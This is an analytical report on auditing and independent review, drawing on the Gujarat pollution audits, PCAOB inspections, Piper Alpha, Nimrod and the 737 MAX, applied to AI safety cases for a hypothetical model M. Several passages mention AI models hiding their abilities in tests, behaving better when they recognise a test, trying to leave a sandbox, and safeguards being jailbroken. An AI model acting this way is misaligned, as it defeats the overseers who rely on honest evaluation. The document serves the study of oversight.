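The legal limit for dust in a plant's smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as below the limit, including 73% between 75% and 100% of it. Back-checks found just 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Plants can save money by cleaning their smoke only as far as the law requires, but that cannot fully explain the auditors' figures. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a safe number than to take a proper sample.

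| Near the end of the second year | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Dust: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust: back-checks just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often audits than back-checks showed a reading within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| All pollutants: average understatement by auditors, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

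For all pollutants together, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors reported 84.5% of readings within the limit, while the back-checks found only 55.7%. So auditors hid at least 65% of violations, and a regulator who trusted a compliant reading would have been wrong at least a third of the time. Under the reform, by the same calculation, auditors hid about 14% of violations, and about 8% of compliant readings were wrong. These shares are minimums, because some auditors may have reported compliant readings as violations, which would cancel out part of the difference.

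In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at a plant outside it. The difference was therefore not just a result of better firms volunteering for the better-paid work. Many auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when the terms of their work changed, although earlier researchers had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

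About six months after the last audits, engineers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how strongly waste water uses up a river's oxygen, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30. If the average effect applied to this measure, the reduction would be about 43 milligrams per litre.

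The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, but most of them stayed above the limit, so the share of readings within it barely rose. Honest audits changed behaviour at these plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on the results. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

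The size of the effect also depends on a few plants under the old rules that had extremely high readings. Capping those readings at the 99th percentile shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the high readings genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also bad. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

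The reform did not bring in the plants that avoided audits altogether. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. The dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been among them. Making reviewers more honest would likewise not help with an AI developer that never submits a safety case.

### Which part of the reform worked

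The researchers randomised the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately, and the researchers expected some parts to fail alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, one known for leniency still gets the work. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

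The evidence on the reform's separate parts is weaker. Auditors in the reformed group reported higher pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy. When a bonus for accuracy began in the second year, their reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The timing suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for it at the same time, so the estimate holds only if nothing else changed for that group alone between the two years.

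The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. When engineers began to back-check plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too.

Higher pay alone probably did little. A truthful audit cost the auditor about $520 more than the usual practice, and the reform raised the average fee by about $420. Many auditors may therefore have earned no more by doing the work properly. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

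Records from other industries bear on the question of who pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the auditors who check whether factories follow a buyer's code of conduct. In a later video abstract, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) report that the data covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audits recorded fewer violations in each of these circumstances:

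- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- the team had visited that supplier before
- the auditors had less experience or training
- every member of the team was male.

Nobody assigned these audit teams at random or repeated their inspections. A factory that pays for its own audit may do so because it is well run, and a team that returns to a factory may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the earlier ones. The data therefore cannot show how many violations an auditor overlooked or concealed. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment and with a study of credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite. In that study, two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

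The finding on repeat visits counts against keeping an AI reviewer with one developer. However, a reviewer may need months to learn how a company trains and tests its models, and Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may be better where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing. Judging by the factory data, familiarity may also make reviewers record less. A developer could keep the benefit of experience by changing only some members of the review team each time, although none of these studies tested this.

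### Inspecting the reviewer

Nobody can check a company's accounts quite the way a back-check does, by repeating a measurement, because the profit depends on judgements, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid. Since 2002, US law has made auditors of listed companies answer to a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may perform such audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Its inspectors examine how an auditor did the work.

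The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company registered with the US securities regulator, including foreign auditors, but some foreign governments do not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies with US registration whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors could not, and found that auditors open to inspection provided higher-quality audits.

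This is an association, because governments did not choose at random which auditors the board could inspect. A country that bars foreign inspectors may also have weaker courts or different business habits, and either could affect its audits. Lamoreaux also had to judge audit quality by indirect measures, since there was no equivalent of the engineering colleges to establish a company's true profit.

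Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, studied the same auditors' other clients, which came from 55 countries and had no US listing. After the board first inspected an auditor, the auditor's work for these clients improved by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. This study is also observational, but because it uses the timing of the first inspection, it does not depend only on differences between countries.

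The two bodies of evidence differ on whether checking some of an auditor's work improves the rest. In Gujarat, audit firms that reported honestly at back-checked plants went on misreporting at plants where they expected no check. The inspected financial auditors, however, also did better work for clients outside the board's remit. One possible reason is that an auditor can falsify pollution readings at one plant and not at another, whereas a financial audit firm may change its training and procedures everywhere after inspectors criticise its methods. If so, checking how a reviewer of AI safety cases works could improve all of its reviews, while rerunning selected tests would mainly improve the reviews in which it expects a rerun.

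The back-checkers also need to be checked. Duflo and colleagues observed the reform for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The colleges that did the back-checks had little reason to collude at first, because they did not compete for these plants' business. Two AI review firms seeking contracts from the same few developers would be less well placed to check each other.

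### Inspecting the company directly

A regulator could send its own inspectors instead of reforming the audit market. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this, which the same economists ran alongside their first experiment. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required that the extra visits be assigned at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

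Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong plants. To examine this, they modeled a regulator that uses a rough signal of each plant's pollution to decide where to send inspectors. In the model, fitted to the experiment's data, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

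The experiment supports only the claim that extra random inspections did little. The factor of three comes from the simulations and depends on the model being right. The model also indicates that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so honest auditors could help.

In the two Gujarat experiments, random back-checks were part of a reform that worked very well, while random inspections achieved little. The difference may be due to how common the misconduct was. Auditors falsified so many readings that a random check had a good chance of finding a false one. Inspectors were looking for the few plants so dirty that the regulator would punish them severely, and random visits usually missed those.

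Random inspections can have a larger effect elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper, examined workplace inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had assigned at random. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. The paper also estimates that the agency could prevent 66% more injuries at inspected workplaces by choosing those where a visit would help most. As in India, the average effect comes from random assignment, but the gain from better targeting is simulated.

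There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could visit all of them, but it would still have to choose which models, claims and records to examine in the time available. The Gujarat results support letting inspectors follow their suspicions, if those suspicions are based on good information. Choosing a smaller share of the checks at random would still be useful, because a developer that can predict what inspectors will suspect knows where it can safely hide something.

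Inspection may also affect whether a company keeps its promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when US industrial facilities that pledged to police themselves went on to comply better with the Clean Air Act, using the period from 1993 to 2003. Close attention from regulators made more difference than threats of punishment, according to *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine article about the research. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their pledges. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

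Another paper, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that pledged to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was none for those with more troubled histories. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had made the pledge. Less scrutiny may be a sensible reward for a facility with a clean record, but it can remove the attention that makes other facilities keep their word.

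Neither study was randomised. Facilities chose whether to make a pledge, and those already planning to improve had more reason to make one. The studies are therefore better evidence of which pledges outsiders can believe than of whether pledging makes a company safer. An AI developer's promise to pause training after a security failure resembles a facility's pledge, and a reader could give it more weight if the company has kept similar promises before. But AI developers have short records, and a clean record on small incidents is weak evidence about a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

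### Which AI claims allow a second measurement

The back-checks in Gujarat could test auditors' honesty because the auditor and the back-checker measured the same thing. They used the same equipment and standard procedures at the same outlet, and compared the result with a legal limit. Pollution varied somewhat from day to day, but such differences tend to average out over many readings. If an auditor's readings were consistently lower than the back-checks, an innocent explanation was unlikely.

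Few claims in the safety case for the chatbot M meet these conditions:

| Claim in M's safety case | Can an outsider measure it again? | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| M solved none of the tasks in test A. | Yes, with the same version of M, the same tasks and the same tools. | The developer misreported the result, unless ordinary variation between runs explains the difference. |
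| M made no attempt to leave its sandbox during testing. | Partly, by reading randomly chosen transcripts that nobody could have edited. | The developer hid an attempt or overlooked it. |
| M's safeguards block 99% of harmful requests. | Partly, by trying new requests. | The developer misreported the figure, or the outsider is better at finding jailbreaks. |
| Tests A and B cover all the abilities that matter. | No. Another expert can only offer another opinion. | One of the experts is biased or mistaken, or the question is open. |
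| M did not hide its ability in the tests. | No. There is no agreed instrument for this. | Each method may be detecting something different. |

Random back-checks suit the first claim and part of the second. The developer would have to keep the tested version of M unchanged, since a later version might behave differently for legitimate reasons. It would also have to give the back-checker the tools and settings that the first testers used. If a safety case contains only a few such results, an outsider might be able to rerun all the cheap tests and choose at random only among the expensive ones.

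The third claim is harder because the result depends on the tester's skill. Competent engineers who measure dust at the same outlet should get roughly the same answer, but one tester may find a jailbreak in an hour that another misses in a month. If a second tester breaks through more often than the first, a reader can use the higher figure as the better estimate of the risk, but the difference does not prove that the first tester lied.

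For judgements such as the fourth claim, a bonus for accuracy could do harm. In Gujarat, an auditor who wanted the bonus had to predict what an instrument would show, and the simplest way to do that was to measure the pollution properly. A reviewer of M who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second expert would have to predict that expert's opinion. The safest answer would then be the conventional one, and a reviewer with an unusual but correct objection would lose the bonus by raising it.

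Checking the measurable claims may also lead developers to choose easier tests. A developer that expects outsiders to rerun a test has a good reason to report the score truthfully, but it can still choose which test to run. The Gujarat auditors could not choose what to measure, because the regulations fixed the list of pollutants and the back-checkers measured them at the same points. AI developers still choose much of what they measure, so back-checks would be more useful if someone else chose at least some of the tests.

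The plants could still influence a reading by running their filters or reducing the load on a boiler that day, because they knew in advance when the auditor would come. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it presents a similar problem. The engineers in Gujarat could arrive unannounced, but a tester of M has to make the test look like ordinary use to the model.

Making reviewers completely honest would solve only part of the problem. If the good external reviewer in the running example hid findings as often as the Gujarat auditors did under the old rules, a case that passed both reviews would have a 7.6% chance of being flawed. At the auditors' rate after the reform, the chance would be 5.4%. Complete honesty would lower it only to the 4.8% given earlier, because the reviewer misses half of the remaining flaws. The estimates for dishonest reviewers are based on rates from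 another industry, and nobody has measured the rate among AI reviewers.

Randomly assigning reviewers would be difficult as well. In Gujarat, dozens of certified firms could audit a textile plant, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and a developer may have good reasons, such as model security, to exclude some of them. A regulator or an industry fund could still choose from a short list and pay the reviewer itself, so that the developer couldn't reward a lenient review with the next contract.

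Financial auditing is the closer precedent for claims that nobody can measure twice. An inspector who cannot tell whether M is hiding its ability can still check whether the reviewer ran the listed tests, examined the transcripts that looked suspicious and recorded junior staff's objections. Such an inspection would be possible only if the AI reviewer kept working papers from the first day. Lamoreaux's results make it plausible that the prospect of inspection would improve the reviews, but a reviewer can follow every procedure carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion about M.

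## Accident inquiries and inspection regimes in older industries

British offshore platforms and nuclear power stations already have all three layers of checking. The company writes the safety case, someone who did not write it reviews it, and a public regulator decides whether the company may proceed and later inspects the site. Inquiries into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 describe how similar arrangements failed.

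### Offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and the explosions and fires killed 167 men. The leak probably occurred because the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance and put a temporary cover over the opening. The platform had a permit-to-work system, a paper procedure for preventing this kind of mistake, but the crew did not follow it consistently. A government inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety.

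After Cullen's report of 1990, the law required a safety case for every offshore installation. Responsibility for safety also moved from the Department of Energy, whose job included encouraging oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, explains that Cullen wanted a mixture of goals and fixed rules. Under a goal, the operator decides how to control a hazard and must justify the decision to the regulator. Wilkinson regulated North Sea platforms for the HSE from 1991 to 2001 and helped to develop the system, which works as follows:

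1. The operator writes the safety case. It identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, such as a fire or a blowout, and argues that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under British law, the operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.
2. The operator lists the safety-critical equipment, meaning anything whose failure could cause a major accident and anything that exists to prevent or limit one. For each item it sets a performance standard. A shutdown valve, for instance, may have to close within a stated number of seconds.
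3. An independent competent person, usually an engineering firm that the operator hires, comments on the list and examines the equipment against the standards, at first and then throughout its life. The operator has to record any reservations this verifier expresses.
4. The regulator assesses the case. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts it.
5. Inspectors visit the installation and compare it with the accepted case. They can order improvements, stop a dangerous activity at once or prosecute.
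6. The operator reviews the whole case at least every five years, and needs the regulator's acceptance again before it makes a major change.

The verifier has a narrower job than most external reviewers of AI. It checks specific things, such as whether a valve closes in the stated time, rather than whether the platform is safe overall, so another engineer could repeat the test and expose a false report. The operator pays the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, which may well tempt some verifiers to be lenient. But the operator cannot quietly drop the verifier's reservation once it is on the record, and a government inspector may turn up and test the same valve.

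Wilkinson considers the regulator the most important factor. He accepts that people who write safety cases suffer from confirmation bias, and says this is why the British and Australian systems require regulators to challenge the cases rigorously. He adds that offshore regulators in those countries have had somewhat higher status and pay than their American counterparts, at least in the past. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the public sector, so this condition may be the hardest to copy.

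### Nuclear power

A British nuclear operator needs a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches a standard set of conditions to each one. The conditions require the licensee to produce safety cases and to have its own arrangements for assessing them. Engineers on the project write the case, and a separate group of the licensee's employees, outside the project's line of management, then independently assesses it. For the most important proposals, the licensee must also consult a nuclear safety committee, which includes people from outside its operations. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons.

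The nuclear licensee appoints everyone involved, so all of this is internal review or close to it. The duty to report rejected advice still makes it more useful to an outsider, because a public authority learns that the experts objected and that the company overruled them. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for a written dissent, but it goes to the training team and the company's leaders to deal with.

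The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks only part of the safety case. Its specialists choose the parts where a mistake would matter most or where the design is new, and trace claims back to the evidence. For example, they might start with the claim that the reactor will shut down in an earthquake, then check the calculations and test records and talk to the engineers who produced them. If the sample is poor, they can look further or send the case back. They can also judge from the sample how well the licensee's own assessors work, since those assessors should have found the same faults. Sampling lets a regulator cover a large case only because someone else has already reviewed all of it.

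The licensee then meets a series of hold points, stages that it may not pass without ONR's permission. On a new power station, these can include pouring the first safety-related concrete, loading fuel and starting the reactor. An operating reactor needs permission to restart after its periodic maintenance shutdown. The regulator can therefore object before the company has spent so much that a change would be difficult. By contrast, OpenAI itself decides whether to proceed in its safety reviews before deployment and release.

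ONR recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, so a nuclear licensee largely pays for its own inspection. But unlike a Gujarat plant under the old rules, it cannot choose a more lenient inspector, refuse the visit or negotiate the fee. A reviewer can therefore be funded by a company and still be independent of its control, as long as the company cannot use the payment to influence the result.

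Nuclear regulators have also had to deal with complex software. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) describes what they expect when an operator wants to use an autonomous robot on a site. The argument for the software has two legs, like the arguments for the protection system at Sizewell B. One leg, called production excellence, is evidence that the developers worked to a high standard. The other, called independent confidence-building measures, is an independent check of the testing programme and of the final software on the hardware that will run it. This check can include statistical testing and static analysis, which looks for faults in the code without running it.

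So neither good development records nor an independent check of an earlier version is enough. The same paper adds that an analysis of a robot's behaviour that ignores its task and location cannot support a safety case by itself. A robot that is safe in an empty corridor may be dangerous beside a tank of radioactive liquid. This requirement is hard to meet for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer does not know in advance most of the tasks it will be given or the places it will be used. The developer of M can describe the model and its safeguards, but the hospital that installs M knows more about what would happen there if it failed.

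### What inspection adds to reading

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London and 31 people died. Lord Cullen led that inquiry too, and heard much evidence about how auditors had checked the railway companies' safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes one witness, a former railway inspector called Major Holden, who complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. He thought some lacked the skill and others believed their only task was to confirm compliance with the accepted case. They seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

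An inspector can find out things that a reader of a safety case cannot, most obviously whether the plant operates as the document describes. Piper Alpha's permit-to-work system could have looked sound in one. Someone had to watch a shift handover or compare the permits with the work in progress to discover that crews did not follow the system.

Inspection also shows whether the company keeps its commitments over time. Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of the Nimrod, found that safety cases for old military aircraft often described the aircraft as they were designed and left out the leaks, wear and repairs of later decades. A reviewer can't detect these changes by rereading the document ten years later, so someone has to inspect the aircraft.

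Finally, inspectors can talk to the people who run the equipment. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft had a safety case. An inspector could have discovered this in an afternoon by asking a few mechanics what the document required of them. Their answers would have been a strong sign that the case had little to do with how people maintained the aircraft.

These checks have fairly direct equivalents at an AI developer. Suppose M's safety case relies on staff answering every serious alert within an hour. A reader can only judge whether an hour is short enough, while an inspector can set off a test alert at three in the morning and time the response. The inspector can also compare the version of M that customers are using with the version in the test records, or ask the engineers on duty which actions by the model would make them shut it down. None of this would establish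 whether tests A and B cover the abilities that matter. That question is about the safety case's argument, and Holden complained that auditors left such questions alone as well.

Inspectors who visit a site can miss as much as reviewers who read its safety case carelessly. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of disease. The plan listed awards the butcher had not won and claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. It also left out the handling of bought-in products, which turned out to be the cause of the outbreak. Environmental health officers inspected the business and missed all of this, although they had the legal power to enter and look. They could have disproved the cooling claim with a thermometer, but to notice the missing section they needed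 to compare the plan with what the shop sold.

The experiments in Gujarat provide better evidence on how often inspectors should visit, and whether to send them at random, than any accident inquiry does.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, in a space without fire suppression. Design changes that manufacturers made between about 1969 and 1989 had created the danger. The British government commissioned an independent inquiry from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

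The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the fire. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third. The Ministry, as the customer, was supposed to check the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser and external reviewer. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the Review's executive summary, describes what each of them did.

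BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards had both labels, so the two percentages cannot be added together. H73, the fire hazard that destroyed XV230, had both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave concluded that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed person to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave believed that proper care over the safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

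QinetiQ's failure was more basic than hiding a flaw or looking only where the insiders had already looked, but its sign-off could still mislead anyone who trusted it. In the running example, a reader who believes an outside reviewer has caught half of the remaining flaws will put the risk at 4.8%. If the reviewer never opened the file, the risk is still 9.1%, and the reader's added confidence is unfounded.

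Before relying on an external review, a reader can therefore ask which documents the reviewer read, how many hours the review took, what questions the reviewer asked and how the developer answered them. QinetiQ could hardly have supplied these details, though they would not prove that a review was good.

Haddon-Cave explains that competent engineers behaved like this because almost everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying, so writing the safety case became a matter of ticking boxes. The Review warns against using a good record in this way. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, it points out that someone looking only at past incidents could have called Piper Alpha safe the day before it exploded. Pressure to save money also contributed, as the military's logistics organisation was under orders to cut its costs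 by 20% in five years. Several reorganisations had also distracted its staff from airworthiness.

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. He said many were very long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and some of the consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Minor hazards received as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process of writing the case rather than its content. He called this a culture of "paper safety" and said that such documents had become positively dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

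He also passed on a list of traps from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. In one of them, the diagram at the front of the case states that every identified hazard has been dealt with acceptably, but the hazard log it cites shows a much less tidy situation. A reader can check the claim by counting the unresolved hazards in the log. A reader of an AI safety case could similarly ask for the full list of defeaters and the status of each, and then read the unresolved ones first.

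Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended making them much shorter and concentrating on the main dangers. They should claim that the operator is controlling the risks, rather than that the system is safe. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to stop authors from assuming safety at the outset. The Ministry of Defence rejected the new name, but it did set up the Military Aviation Authority to provide independent regulation. Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry's procurement organisation, counts the authority's creation among the most significant results of the Review. The authority kept the term "safety case", and its manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case and on Kelly's traps.

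Haddon-Cave's recommendation about who should write safety cases is harder to apply to AI. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them rather than leave the work to industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Royal Air Force could do this because it had operated Nimrods for decades. An AI developer is in a similar position to BAE Systems, and a hospital that installs M is in a similar position to the Air Force, but the hospital has no access to M's training or internal tests. It can write the part about its own wards and staff. For the rest, it has to read what the developer supplies, and it needs enough expertise to be what the Review calls an "intelligent customer".

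### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAX airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified as safe. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted in a new position, made it less stable in some conditions.

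The FAA had the legal power to examine every part of the design, but it delegated much of the work. Under an arrangement called organization designation authorization, it lets a manufacturer select employees to decide on the FAA's behalf whether a component meets the rules. Boeing pays the authorised representatives it selects. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that some of them could not communicate effectively with the FAA's specialists because they had to go through Boeing's management. In this report's terms, delegation turns part of a regulatory inspection into internal review, although the resulting certificate still carries the regulator's name.

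The committee's longer report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traces what happened to important information about MCAS:

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or decided | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of this told the FAA. |
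| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. | The committee found no evidence that the representative passed this on. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The FAA approved the removal. The officials who did so learned of the redesign only after the first crash. |
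| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and about faulty sensor data. | The representative did not inform the FAA. |

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the officials who let Boeing remove mention of it from the manual were relying on a description of an earlier, weaker version that had gone out of date hours before. A regulator would be in the same position if it approved M in March and learned in June that the developer had given M new tools. Its position would be worse if it never learned of the change.

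Boeing had no legal duty to report the simulator result, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee called Boeing's failure to report it inexcusable and argued that the law should require disclosure. By Grossman's reasoning, a sceptical regulator would have assumed the worst when Boeing gave no figure for response time, but the committee found that the FAA did not ask enough questions. Boeing's own judgement of what was important also helped to determine what the FAA examined, because the company did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, and that classification would have attracted more scrutiny.

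In 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The survey is evidence of the climate in which the representatives worked, but not of how many gave way to pressure or over which decisions. Those who did not respond may have felt more pressure or less. Even so, if more than a quarter of a company's internal reviewers are afraid to report interference, an outsider cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence that none occurred.

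The FAA's own staff had similar worries. In a draft survey of its aviation safety employees, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems. The committee also describes FAA managers who overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, for instance over lightning protection on another airliner, the 787. If the committee is right, ending delegation would not have been enough, because FAA managers had come to share many of Boeing's priorities even though the agency took no fees from the company for a favourable answer.

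Democratic staff wrote the report, and some of its language is accusatory. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee itself says that some failures to pass on information did not break them. It concludes that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months prove that the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". The crashes prove that compliance did not guarantee safety. They are much weaker evidence against delegation in general, because the report also notes that aviation had become markedly safer over the previous two decades, when the FAA was also delegating work to manufacturers.

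A government that wants to regulate frontier AI but has too few engineers may find it attractive to delegate some of the work to the developer's staff, who know the model best. The 737 MAX suggests that these delegates would need protection from dismissal and a way to report to the regulator without going through their managers. The regulator would also have to decide for itself which parts of the system are critical, and keep enough expertise to tell when a delegate's answer is incomplete.

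### What inquiries cannot show

Accident inquiries are by far the best way older industries have of finding out how a particular check failed, because they usually have much better access than any reviewer had before the accident. The congressional committee received about 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from whistleblowers. It could trace a single decision from an internal email to its effect in the cockpit.

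Accident inquiries examine only failures. Suppose there are 1,000 safety cases, ten of the systems have accidents, and inquiries find that in eight of the ten the independent adviser never read the case. Whether unread cases are linked to accidents depends on how often advisers also failed to read the other 990. If they failed to read 792 of them, the accident rate is 1% whether or not the adviser read the case. If they failed to read only 99, the rate is about 7.5% for unread cases and 0.2% for the rest. The inquiries would report the same findings in both situations, so someone would also have to examine the cases that did not end in an accident, which public inquiries do not do.

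Investigators know in hindsight which hazard killed people, so they can see that H73 deserved attention. The Nimrod team had many other open hazards on its list, most of which never caused a fire. Haddon-Cave's judgement that a careful safety case would have saved XV230 is counterfactual but plausible, because the danger of fuel close to a very hot pipe is easy to understand.

Accident inquiries are good evidence that a failure is possible and of how it happens, but not of how common it is. A reader of M's safety case can use the inquiries into the Nimrod and 737 MAX accidents as a list of things to check, but can't learn from them what proportion of external advisers sign without reading or how many delegated employees keep quiet.

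### Whether safety case regimes reduce accidents

If safety cases work, industries that require them should have fewer major accidents than they would otherwise have had. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, has claimed that some industries, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates after adopting them. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the British system started, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced. His reply shows that her claim is unsupported, but it does not establish that the system reduced accidents.

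Wilkinson accepts that major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases work, and that many other things influence them. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain introduced safety cases, gave the offshore industry a new regulator and tightened the rules on emergency shutdown valves within a few years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. Nobody can identify a particular disaster that a safety case prevented. Ordinary injury statistics do not help much either, because a company can be good at preventing falls and crushed fingers and still be at high risk of an explosion.

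British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in more than 30 years under the safety case system. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that safety cases work. As a rough calculation, suppose that such a disaster would occur on average once in 20 years without safety cases, and that safety cases either halve this rate or do nothing. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is 47% if they halve the rate and 22% if they do nothing. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 68% confident that safety cases work. The other changes since 1988 could explain the record just as well.

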